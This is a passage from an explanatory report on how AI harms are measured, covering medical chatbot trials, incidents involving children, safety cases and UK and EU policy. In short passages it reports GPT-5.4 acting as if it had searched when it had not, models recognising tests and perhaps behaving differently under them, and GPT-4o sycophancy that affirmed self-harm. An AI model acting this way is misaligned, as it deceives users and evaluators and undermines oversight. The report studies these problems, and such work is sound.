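Two common kinds of test would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the human participants with AI models playing patients, which named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' choices of action only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult, and their lists of conditions did not predict this at all.

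The fall from 95% to below 35% was in naming the condition, which matters less to a patient than knowing whether to call an ambulance. On that decision, the models alone were right only 56% of the time, and people using them did about 12 points worse. The control group did no better, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots made people's decisions more dangerous. But despite the models' good test scores, using them brought no benefit over what people already do at home. That should worry a health service that wants to make a chatbot patients' first point of contact.

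Results might differ for people who are really ill, since participants earned £2.25 for acting out a written case. Someone with an actual headache could answer questions that the script didn't cover, but might also be too frightened or confused to describe the symptoms well. Medical training doesn't guarantee a better result. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and worse than the AI alone.

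### Reported harm to children

Researchers can't ethically put children in serious danger, so much of the evidence about harm to them comes from news reports and court cases. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues analysed 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from a monitor run by the OECD and the rest from two other public collections, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. The incidents involve chatbots, image generators, recommendation algorithms and self-driving taxis.

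After a pilot round, two researchers independently coded each incident and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded one main harm to the child, one wider harm to society and the failure most directly involved.

| Main harm to the child | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 | Pupils make and share fake nude images of a classmate |
| Psychological | 409 | An algorithm shows a vulnerable teenager more and more content about suicide |
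| Autonomy | 135 | Police handcuff a student because of a false alarm |
| Physical and health | 85 | A robot in a shopping centre knocks a child over |
| Privacy | 75 | A system exposes a child's private data |
| Other | 40 | Financial loss |
| Unclear from the reports | 112 | |

Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents, or 59%, to the way people and organizations deployed, governed or used the system. For example, Snapchat added a chatbot to an app that many children use, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Deliberate or improper misuse accounted for another 297 incidents, failures of the model itself for 196 and poor handling of data for 59. The researchers conclude that testing the model alone is not enough to anticipate the harms most often reported for children.

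The counts of causes are less reliable than the counts of harms. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders agreed less about causes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67) than about harms (0.73). Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about causes provisional.

Some incidents are also hard to attribute to one cause. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a model failure, but they argue that the false alarm was an ordinary error that became serious because nobody had to confirm it before the police responded. Either a more accurate model or a person checking the camera could have prevented the harm.

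The large number of dignity harms matters to the debate about moral harm. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn photographs of girls at their school into fake nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so a test of how it treated its users would have missed the harm to them. Jiao and colleagues classed this as a harm to dignity rather than a psychological harm because it lay in how the images depicted the girls. A girl who never saw the images, or was not upset by them, would still have suffered this harm.

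But this category is narrower than its name suggests. Sexualization and sexual exploitation make up 447 of its 475 incidents, and the coders put none under the headings for dehumanization, stigmatization and marginalization. The study is good evidence that AI is involved in many reported sexual wrongs against children, which almost everyone already considers serious. It provides little evidence about less visible wrongs such as Leila's rejection by the bank, which a journalist would probably never hear about.

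Restrictions on the model can also help with sexual images. An image generator that blocked requests to undress people in photographs would have prevented at least some of these incidents, even those that the coders attributed to malicious users or weak governance. Jiao and colleagues similarly think the decisive safeguard in Almendralejo would have been a limit on what the app could generate.

Jiao and colleagues didn't record whether the systems had passed any safety tests, despite the paper's title. Some of them, such as the app in Almendralejo, may never have undergone one. The study shows that harm often involves more than the model, but it can't show how often a good test result gave false reassurance.

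### How common are such failures?

Incident collections don't include the total number of uses, so nobody can turn the 1,331 incidents into a rate. They also over-represent events that make news. Police and reporters will come to a school where fake nude images are circulating, but probably not to the home of a boy who gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers a chatbot. One product can generate many reports, and the sources are mostly in English. The choice of collection also matters a great deal, since most of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

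The number of recorded AI incidents can rise even when incidents per use fall. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite Stanford's counts of AI incidents of all kinds, which rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They call these figures severe underestimates, and they are probably right that most harm goes unreported. But they also treat the rise as a sign that safety work is falling further behind the spread of AI. If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2023, recorded incidents per use fell. Journalists may also have become more interested in reporting incidents.

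Williams and Scurrell's main argument, which doesn't depend on these counts, is that developers test their systems for a typical adult, although children and older people are often easier to harm. This fits the ratings in *Safe for Whom?*, and it gives testers a practical reason to include users of different ages.

A company that keeps records of conversations knows how many took place, so it can estimate what share were harmful. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company where four of the six researchers work. They first ran four published safety tests on Ash and six general-purpose models. In one test, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for the other models. In two of the tests, nearly every reply passed, so the results could no longer distinguish the models.

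The researchers then examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, to see whether people who mentioned suicide or self-injury received crisis information, such as a helpline number. Ash has a separate program that scans for such messages and displays this information. An AI grader looked for cases the program had missed, and clinicians confirmed 80. In 77 of these, Ash itself had provided the information during the conversation. In the other three, which involved self-injury, it had not.

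One person in those three conversations later wrote that the urge to cut had gone away after talking to Ash. The conversation still counts as a failure because Ash gave no crisis information. Someone else could receive a helpline number and hurt themselves anyway. So even an audit of real conversations may measure what the system did without showing what happened to the person.

The AI grader could have missed some cases too, so clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Only six mentioned suicide or self-injury, and Ash provided crisis information in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude, using the rule of three, that Ash fails in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But most conversations carry no such risk, so Ash has nothing to miss in them. Among people who do mention suicide or self-injury, the failure rate could be almost 40%, because even at that rate Ash would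 have about a 5% chance of responding correctly six times out of six. The result for the 80 cases is more reassuring, but it covers only cases the AI grader found.

### Can better tests predict what happens in use?

The best evidence that test results agree with behaviour in use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. AI graders counted how often the replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the newer model's release, the same graders counted misbehaviour in its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases of GPT-5 models.

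The predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right only 54% of the time.

The correlation of 0.91 overstates how well the method predicts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The method did better than that assumption for behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which developers most need to know about.

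Williams and colleagues underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of one million.

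Models can often recognize a test and might behave differently in one. Replaying real conversations may also reduce this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary tests as tests. It labeled about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones.

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's conversations, but they can use public ones. Predictions based on a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent data.

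All of this concerns whether two measurements of what the model writes agree. Closer agreement is an improvement because a developer who knows how often a model will misbehave can decide whether to release it. But a developer could have predicted GPT-4o's replies perfectly without learning that people in Bean and colleagues' experiment would fail to use the good ones.

### Do newer models narrow the gap?

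Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and chatbots have improved greatly since then. A better chatbot might have helped the participants by asking about missing symptoms, or by recommending one clear course of action instead of listing possible conditions. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether users will benefit. Repeating the experiment with current models would test this.

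OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the chatbot's 960 replies to 60 scenarios written by clinicians. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Some of these cases involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes.

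This result is alarming, but it comes from a test without real users. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a newer test of medical chatbots, notes that such studies usually give the chatbot a finished description of the case and collect a single judgment of its urgency. According to the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI raised a similar objection, saying that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people ask follow-up questions and give more context.

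That is a reasonable objection to treating 52% as the failure rate in use, but conversation can also make the results worse. GPT-4o did much better when it read Bean and colleagues' complete scenarios than when people described the symptoms to it. OpenAI would need a trial with users to show that ChatGPT Health is different.

Google has begun to test its medical chatbot, AMIE, with real patients. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes a study by Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One hundred adults told AMIE their symptoms in connection with urgent-care appointments and could discuss its suggested diagnoses with a clinician. Unlike Bean and colleagues' participants, these patients had real symptoms. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made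 anyone's care safer. Because a clinician was involved, it also can't show what would happen to someone who asked AMIE for advice at home and had to decide alone whether to go to hospital.

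## How can moral and sectoral harms be assessed?

A trial with real users can show whether an AI system causes harm, but someone first has to decide which harms to look for. Safety engineers have methods for this, and some researchers have extended them to moral harms.

An imaginary benefits office shows how these methods work. It pays a disability allowance of £400 a month to people on low incomes and has bought an AI assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads and summarises each claimant's form and medical letters, recommends "pay", "refuse" or "ask for more evidence", and drafts the reply. An official makes the decision, and claimants can appeal.

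### From losses to constraints

STPA, the method of hazard analysis based on Leveson's work, starts with the losses to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. The benefits office might list these losses:

- A claimant goes without money they were entitled to, and becomes ill, hungry or homeless.
- A claimant suffers serious distress.
- The office refuses a claim without giving a reason that the claimant can understand and challenge.
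- The office treats an honest person as a fraudster.
- Public money goes to people who aren't entitled to it.

An unexplained refusal is a moral harm even when the refusal is correct. Suppose Daniel earns slightly too much to qualify, and his letter says only that his claim "did not meet the criteria". He hasn't lost any money he was due, but the office has denied him the chance to check its reasoning. An analyst who listed only injuries and lost money would miss this harm.

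The next step is to identify hazards, which Kroll and colleagues describe as states of the system that come before a loss. In Daniel's case, the hazard is a refusal letter that nobody in the office can explain. It has not yet been sent, so the office can still stop it. Other hazards include a file missing a medical letter and an unchecked fraud warning.

The analyst then maps who controls whom. The ministry sets rules and targets, managers give officials their caseloads, the assistant influences officials through its recommendations, and officials decide claims. Information should also flow back up, for example when a claimant wins an appeal. Each decision or instruction on the map is a control action. In STPA, a control action can be unsafe in four ways.

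| What goes wrong | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts when they should | The official doesn't ask for a missing medical letter |
| Somebody acts when they shouldn't | The official confirms a refusal without knowing the reason for it |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The office stops a payment before the claimant can reply |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The office leaves a fraud warning on the file after clearing the claimant |

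Each example leads to a constraint that the whole system has to meet. The office must not send a refusal until an official has recorded the rule and the evidence that decided the claim. It must not stop a payment until the claimant has had, say, 14 days to reply.

Finally, the analyst works out how the system could break a constraint even if everyone means well. Suppose the software won't release a refusal until the official fills in a box marked "reason", but the assistant does this automatically. An official with 12 minutes per claim will probably click "accept". The assistant has worked as designed and the official has followed the procedure, but Daniel still gets a refusal that nobody has thought about. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen without any component failing, and that people under pressure may treat completing safety tasks as the goal in itself.

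Removing a hazard is usually better than guarding against it. The office could, for example, prevent the assistant from recommending refusals. But officials might then learn to treat "ask for more evidence" as a hint to refuse, so the analyst would have to ask the four questions again about the new design.

### Why not just make the assistant more accurate?

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a policy brief from Delft University of Technology, Dobbe (2025) argues that much work on AI safety confuses safety with reliability. The brief responds to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts defined the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

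Like Leveson, Dobbe argues that an unsafe system can have reliable components and a safe system can have unreliable ones. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, for example, but flying is still safe because crews get updated measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

Both points apply to the benefits office. An assistant could perfectly apply a rule as harsh as the one in the Dutch childcare scandal. An assistant that misreads one medical letter in 20 might do little harm if the office sends every claimant its summary and waits for corrections before deciding. Some claimants would be too ill to reply, though, so the office would also have to find and help them.

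Dobbe warns against leaving users to catch faults they can't reasonably be expected to see. The official with 12 minutes per claim could become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

Dobbe claims that people have also used system-safety methods to promote fairness, justice, access and privacy, but the brief doesn't show how well this worked. The benefits example suggests that the methods can deal with a moral harm that an analyst can describe as an event, such as sending a letter without a reason. They would be less useful for a vague loss such as "claimants feel like second-class citizens", because it is hard to say which state of the system comes just before it.

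Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that simpler software may be the better choice where safety is critical. That is too sweeping for every use, but it is good advice for parts of this office's work. An ordinary program can check whether Daniel's income is over the limit and show the calculation, because the check is arithmetic. The office could use the language model only to find relevant passages in medical letters.

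### A bow-tie diagram in words

Bow-tie analysis deals with one unwanted event at a time. As Fearnley and colleagues explain, the analyst puts the event in the centre of a diagram, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls go between the event and its consequences. For an unexplained refusal, the diagram would contain the following, from left to right:

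| Causes | Preventive controls | Event | Reactive controls | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommends refusal without citing evidence | The software rejects any recommendation that lacks a page reference | | The letter gives the number of an official who can reopen the claim | The claimant can't tell what to challenge |
| Officials have too little time to read the file | Managers allow extra time for refusals | The office sends a refusal that nobody there can explain | The office makes emergency payments during an appeal | The claimant falls behind with the rent |
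| The assistant applies an old version of the rules | The office retests the assistant after every rule change | | The office rechecks similar refusals | Other claimants get the same wrong answer |

More detailed diagrams include escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a control. For example, a phone number does little good if callers wait 90 minutes, and extra reading time may disappear when two officials are off sick.

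Reactive controls work better for some of these consequences than for others. An emergency payment can cover the rent. A later explanation would help Daniel decide whether to appeal, but the office would still have refused him without giving a reason. For moral harms, the office therefore has to rely more on prevention.

People without engineering training can read a bow-tie diagram easily, but it shows causes as separate lines even though they may reinforce each other. For example, if officials accept nearly every recommendation and the developer trains the next version on their decisions, the assistant will learn to repeat its own mistakes. STPA's map of who controls whom is better for finding feedback loops like this.

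### How can a safety case include moral claims?

A safety case combines the results of such analyses into an argument that other people can check. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. The offshore oil, railway and, most recently, high-rise housing industries adopted them after their own disasters.

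*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The benefits office might claim that its officials can explain every refusal. As evidence, an auditor could pick 300 refusals at random and ask the responsible officials to explain them. If the officials gave good reasons for all 300, the rule of three would support a claim that they can explain at least 99% of refusals, but not that they can explain every one. The argument would also have to show that officials take as much care when they don't expect an audit.

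Lee and colleagues list several types of argument, including normative arguments, which are based on a standard of what ought to happen, and comparative ones, such as "the assistant does no worse than the existing service". They point out that developers often compare AI with human or automated arrangements that nobody formally certified. If officials failed to explain one refusal in ten, an assistant that failed equally often would pass such a comparison.

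Researchers at the University of York have gone further and designed a template for arguing that a use of AI is ethically acceptable as a whole. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, adapt four principles from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the people affected should benefit.
- Non-maleficence: the system should not cause them unjustified harm.
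- Respect for autonomy: they should be able to live by their own reasons and motives.
- Justice: benefits, risks and limits on autonomy should fall fairly across groups.

Transparency supports all four, because nobody can check the argument without information about the system and the decisions behind it.

The template's main claim is that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system in its intended setting. That doesn't require everyone to agree. A fraudster may object to any check on claims, but that objection isn't reasonable. Daniel, however, could reasonably object to a system that gives him no reasons.

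Assessors fill in a table for benefits, another for remaining risks and a third for limits on autonomy, and then look at all three together. Porter and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary robotaxi service. For the benefits office, a combined table might look like this:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants with common conditions | A decision in days instead of weeks | A wrong refusal | They can't opt out of the assistant |
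| Claimants with rare conditions | Very little | A higher chance of a wrong refusal | They can't opt out of the assistant |
| Officials | Less reading and typing | Blame for errors they couldn't see | Pressure to accept recommendations |
| Taxpayers | Lower running costs | Payments to people who aren't entitled | None |

Porter and colleagues would not let any group bear only risk, or bear risk for a minimal benefit without compensation. Claimants with rare conditions come close to bearing only risk, and they clearly bear risk for a minimal benefit without compensation. The office could use the time it saves on common conditions to have a specialist handle their claims. If the office can't fix the problem, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that using the system would be unacceptable. The assessors also have to check that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities.

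The template also covers Leila's rejection by the bank. Porter and colleagues accept that discrimination doesn't always cause harm, but they put it under non-maleficence because it plausibly always could cause unjustified harm. They also want an AI system to respond to features of a situation that the people affected would endorse as relevant. Many claimants would accept that their income should affect the decision, but few would say the same of their spelling.

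The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument connects this ethical reasoning with engineering. Its four parts cover ethics, the safety of the whole system, models built for a specific purpose and general-purpose models. In the benefits office, the ethical claim would be that claimants can challenge every refusal. At the system level, this requires officials to record their reasons, and at the model level, it requires the assistant to cite the right page of the file. If tests then show that 4% of its citations are wrong, the assessors have to reconsider whether the ethical claim holds.

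In the BIG argument, safety is one ethical principle among several, and Habli and colleagues want to avoid making a system safer in ways that unjustifiably reduce fairness or autonomy. An assessor could therefore use this framework to address unexplained refusals without calling them safety failures.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise, as an official review found after a British military Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call this "paper safety". They criticise many safety cases for advanced AI because developers build the model first and then argue that tests found nothing wrong with it. A proper safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. The benefits office would have to start its safety case before buying the assistant, when it could still decide to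 hire more officials instead.

### Three layers of evaluation

The claims in a safety case need evidence from several kinds of test. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposed an influential way to organise these tests into three layers. Capability evaluation tests the AI system's outputs and abilities, human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation examines the system's effects on institutions, society, the economy and the environment.

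The benefits office could apply all three:

- **Capability:** Give the assistant 1,000 old claims and check its summaries, recommendations and citations.
- **Human interaction:** Put deliberate mistakes into some recommendations and see how many officials notice, and ask claimants to explain their letters in their own words.
- **Systemic impact:** Compare regions with and without the assistant, looking at refusals by ethnic group, successful appeals and the number of eligible people who apply.

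A good result in one layer can hide a problem in another. For example, officials may stop opening the file because the assistant's citations are nearly always right. Some effects appear only at scale. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label data for AI, summarises the framework and gives political polarisation as an example. In the benefits system, eligible people might stop applying because they have heard that "the computer always says no".

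An assessor can use the framework to decide where to look, but the office still needs the list of losses and the constraints to decide which results are acceptable.

### Field tests, staged release and incident reports

More recent work focuses more on what happens after a system leaves the laboratory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends field tests that, like drug trials, start small under controlled conditions and expand gradually. It also calls for shared incident reporting and clear procedures for raising concerns inside organisations.

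Testing before release can miss harms. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic, and the model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

The benefits office could first run the assistant without showing officials its recommendations, and compare these with the officials' decisions. It could then use the assistant in one office and have a second official reread every refusal. If that went well, it could introduce the assistant in other offices in random order, which would allow a fair comparison. It should decide in advance what results would make it stop the rollout, such as more than one unexplained refusal in 200. The first claimants would bear the most risk, so the office should promise to correct mistakes quickly and pay what it owes them.

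Reports of incidents can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but a benefits office can't rely on claimants to file reports. Daniel may not know that AI had anything to do with his letter. Officials are better placed to report mistakes, including those they catch before a letter goes out, provided they don't get into trouble for it. Habli and colleagues note that human oversight suffers when staff don't feel safe to disagree with an AI system.

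Informal sources can also reveal harms early. Dai and colleagues, cited in the Singapore Consensus, found that posts about emotional dependence on ChatGPT rose sharply on a Reddit forum almost six months before the mainstream media reported the problem. Advice centres and claimants' forums might give a similar early warning of harms from AI used in welfare benefits.

### Can anyone weigh an unexplained refusal against an injury?

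Moral harms and injuries have no common unit, and none of these methods provides one. An analyst using STPA can still set constraints, such as requiring officials to record their reasons, without calculating how bad an unexplained refusal is. Porter and colleagues keep benefits, risks and limits on autonomy in separate tables instead of adding them up. They acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to measure hazards such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, and how much of each is tolerable.

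The office can set a separate limit for each loss, but it will still have to make trade-offs. If it has £100,000 to spend on either fuller explanations or faster emergency payments, a table can show what each option would achieve, but someone still has to choose between them.

Physical safety involves similar choices. British regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". As Feakins and colleagues explain, a company may stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Officials can make that comparison for deaths by putting a money value on preventing one, but there is no accepted value for preventing an unexplained refusal. Because these harms have no common scale, there is good reason not to give the assistant a single risk score.

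### What if the people affected disagree?

Porter and colleagues propose a procedure based on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Experts from several fields and representatives of the people affected move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts. They adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. An independent person, such as an ethicist, keeps the discussion focused on what the group could justify to everyone affected.

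This can work when people want different but compatible things. One group of claimants may want full medical reasons in the letter, while another worries that relatives will open it. The office could send a short letter and give the full reasons on request.

Other disagreements are harder to resolve because the template has no independent test of who is right. Taxpayers' representatives may want the assistant to look for signs of fraud, while claimants may object to any suspicion without evidence, and each side could think the other unreasonable. Porter and colleagues also recognise that powerful participants might dominate the discussion. The ministry would have lawyers and a budget, and it would be responsible for accepting the remaining risk, although claimants would bear most of that risk.

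Refusing to use the assistant until everyone agrees isn't neutral either, because claimants would keep waiting weeks for a decision. In a democracy, elected politicians and courts have to settle some of these questions. The procedure can still give them a record of who objected and why.

### Do long causal chains defeat prediction?

Fearnley and colleagues consider systemic harms intractable for current safety methods, and the Singapore Consensus accepts that effects on society are diffuse and hard to assess with confidence. But an office can often measure something near the start of a causal chain, just as it can measure a chimney's emissions.

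Suppose officials fail to explain 2% of refusals without the assistant, and the office wants to know whether the assistant raises this to 4%. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140 refusals per group. Now suppose the office wants to know whether the assistant doubles the share of claimants who become homeless, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. It would need about 235,000 claimants per group. (If the office randomly assigned whole offices instead of individual claims, both numbers would be higher.)

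In this example, the moral harm is much easier to measure than homelessness because it is far more common. An early measure is less useful when nobody knows how it relates to the final harm. The office could survey trust in the benefits system, for instance, but it would struggle to separate the assistant's influence from that of a recession or a change of government. Introducing the assistant region by region would help the office isolate local effects, but not a national loss of trust that spreads through the news.

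### Do these methods reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases are effective. Habli and colleagues, who support them, acknowledge critics' point that robust evidence is lacking, and say that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible. Leveson is among the critics they cite.

Dobbe argues that planes would never have won the public's trust without system safety. That is plausible, but engines, weather forecasts and training also improved over the same decades, so aviation's record can't show how much the safety methods contributed. It shows even less about moral harms, which those methods were never mainly meant to address.

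The York template is at an earlier stage. Porter and colleagues say they would consider it effective if people could use it in practice, it revealed issues that other methods missed, and it led to changes that made a system's effects fairer. In the longer term, they would look for systems that people welcome more and adopt more widely. The template could meet the first two conditions in an office that still sends out as many unexplained refusals as before.

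Field trials measure what happens to people, but a trial reduces harm only if someone acts on a bad result. According to the Singapore Consensus, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them.

A ministry with 40 benefits offices, for example, could test these methods by carrying out the full hazard analysis and safety case in 20 of them, chosen at random, and making only its usual checks in the rest. After a year, it could compare the numbers of unexplained refusals and successful appeals between the two groups.

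## Which harms do laws, laboratories and researchers count as AI safety?

A benefits office is more likely to test whether its software refuses claims without explanation if someone requires it to. Nearly every official list of AI safety risks includes weapons and cyberattacks. Fewer include unfair treatment, which governments and companies often handle under another name or leave to another body.

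### The UK drops bias but keeps psychological harm

The UK gave its AI Safety Institute a broad remit in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans for early tests in four areas: abilities that could help criminals or weapons makers, societal impacts, weak safeguards and loss of control. The societal impacts included psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. The institute expected to study some of these after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used the model. By February 2024, it was also testing for societal impacts before release, according to the trade association techUK (2024).

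The institute listed many harms but had little power over them. It wasn't a regulator, took no responsibility for release decisions and didn't intend to certify any system as safe.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In it, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had never done much about bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, so it may have done little about part of the 2023 list.

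Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that offered a total of up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had promised to tackle.

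The new remit extends beyond weapons and crime. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas, including "human influence", which covers manipulation and deception, and "societal resilience". The institute says its resilience team was set up partly in response to chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that were undermining learning in schools. It has also awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting systems such as healthcare and financial markets, according to *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Its researchers also use STPA, the method that the imaginary benefits office applied to refusals, but they use it to study loss of control.

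After its change of name, the institute still covers psychological harm and some sectoral harms, but it no longer covers bias, the harm closest to Leila's. The institute says it concentrates on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security. A biased lending model could do widespread harm if every bank used it, but that harm would be hard to call a threat to national security.

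In November 2026 the government turned its attention to AI that can improve itself without human direction. The institute had warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham read the warning to a committee of MPs, one of whom published the transcript (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

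- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. None of the four mentions discrimination or dignity, though the second and third could cover them, depending on what counts as an incident. A definition limited to cyberattacks and loss of control would exclude the case of an office that sent thousands of unexplained refusals. The institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

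### The EU protects rights alongside safety

The European Union has gone furthest in giving moral harms legal weight, without redefining safety. The purpose of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a high level of protection for "health, safety" and "fundamental rights". The Act defines risk much as engineers do, but the harm can be a violation of someone's rights.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to report any "serious incident". The term covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider that discovered its lending software had been rejecting people because of their ethnicity would therefore have to report it, as it would a fatal accident.

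An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. One is to be part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device or a lift. The other is to have a use in one of eight listed areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

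This approach is sectoral because the same model can be high-risk in a benefits office but not in a bookshop. The list would cover both Leila's loan and Daniel's disability allowance if they lived in the EU. A system in a listed area can be exempt from the rules if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, but not if it profiles people.

The Act bans some uses of AI outright, including subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them into a choice that causes significant harm or is likely to. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial. A chatbot that manipulated a depressed user into self-harm could meet this test. The case of the man who becomes bored by his sister's troubles after a year with a companion chatbot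 probably wouldn't, since he is content and has lost no money. The Act doesn't ban manipulation merely because it wrongs the user.

The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Such a delay would mostly affect people like Daniel, because the high-risk rules are the part of the Act that deals with sectoral harm.

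The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives less weight to rights. Published in July 2025, the code is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether the model creates other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they are the first to judge whether such a risk is serious enough to need a full assessment.

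### American law separates catastrophe from unfairness

Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that two American documents used "safety" in almost opposite senses. In its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the White House asked for "safe and effective systems" and was concerned with discrimination and harm during ordinary use. California's bill SB 1047 (2024) was about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a model could meet either document's standard of safety and fail the other's.

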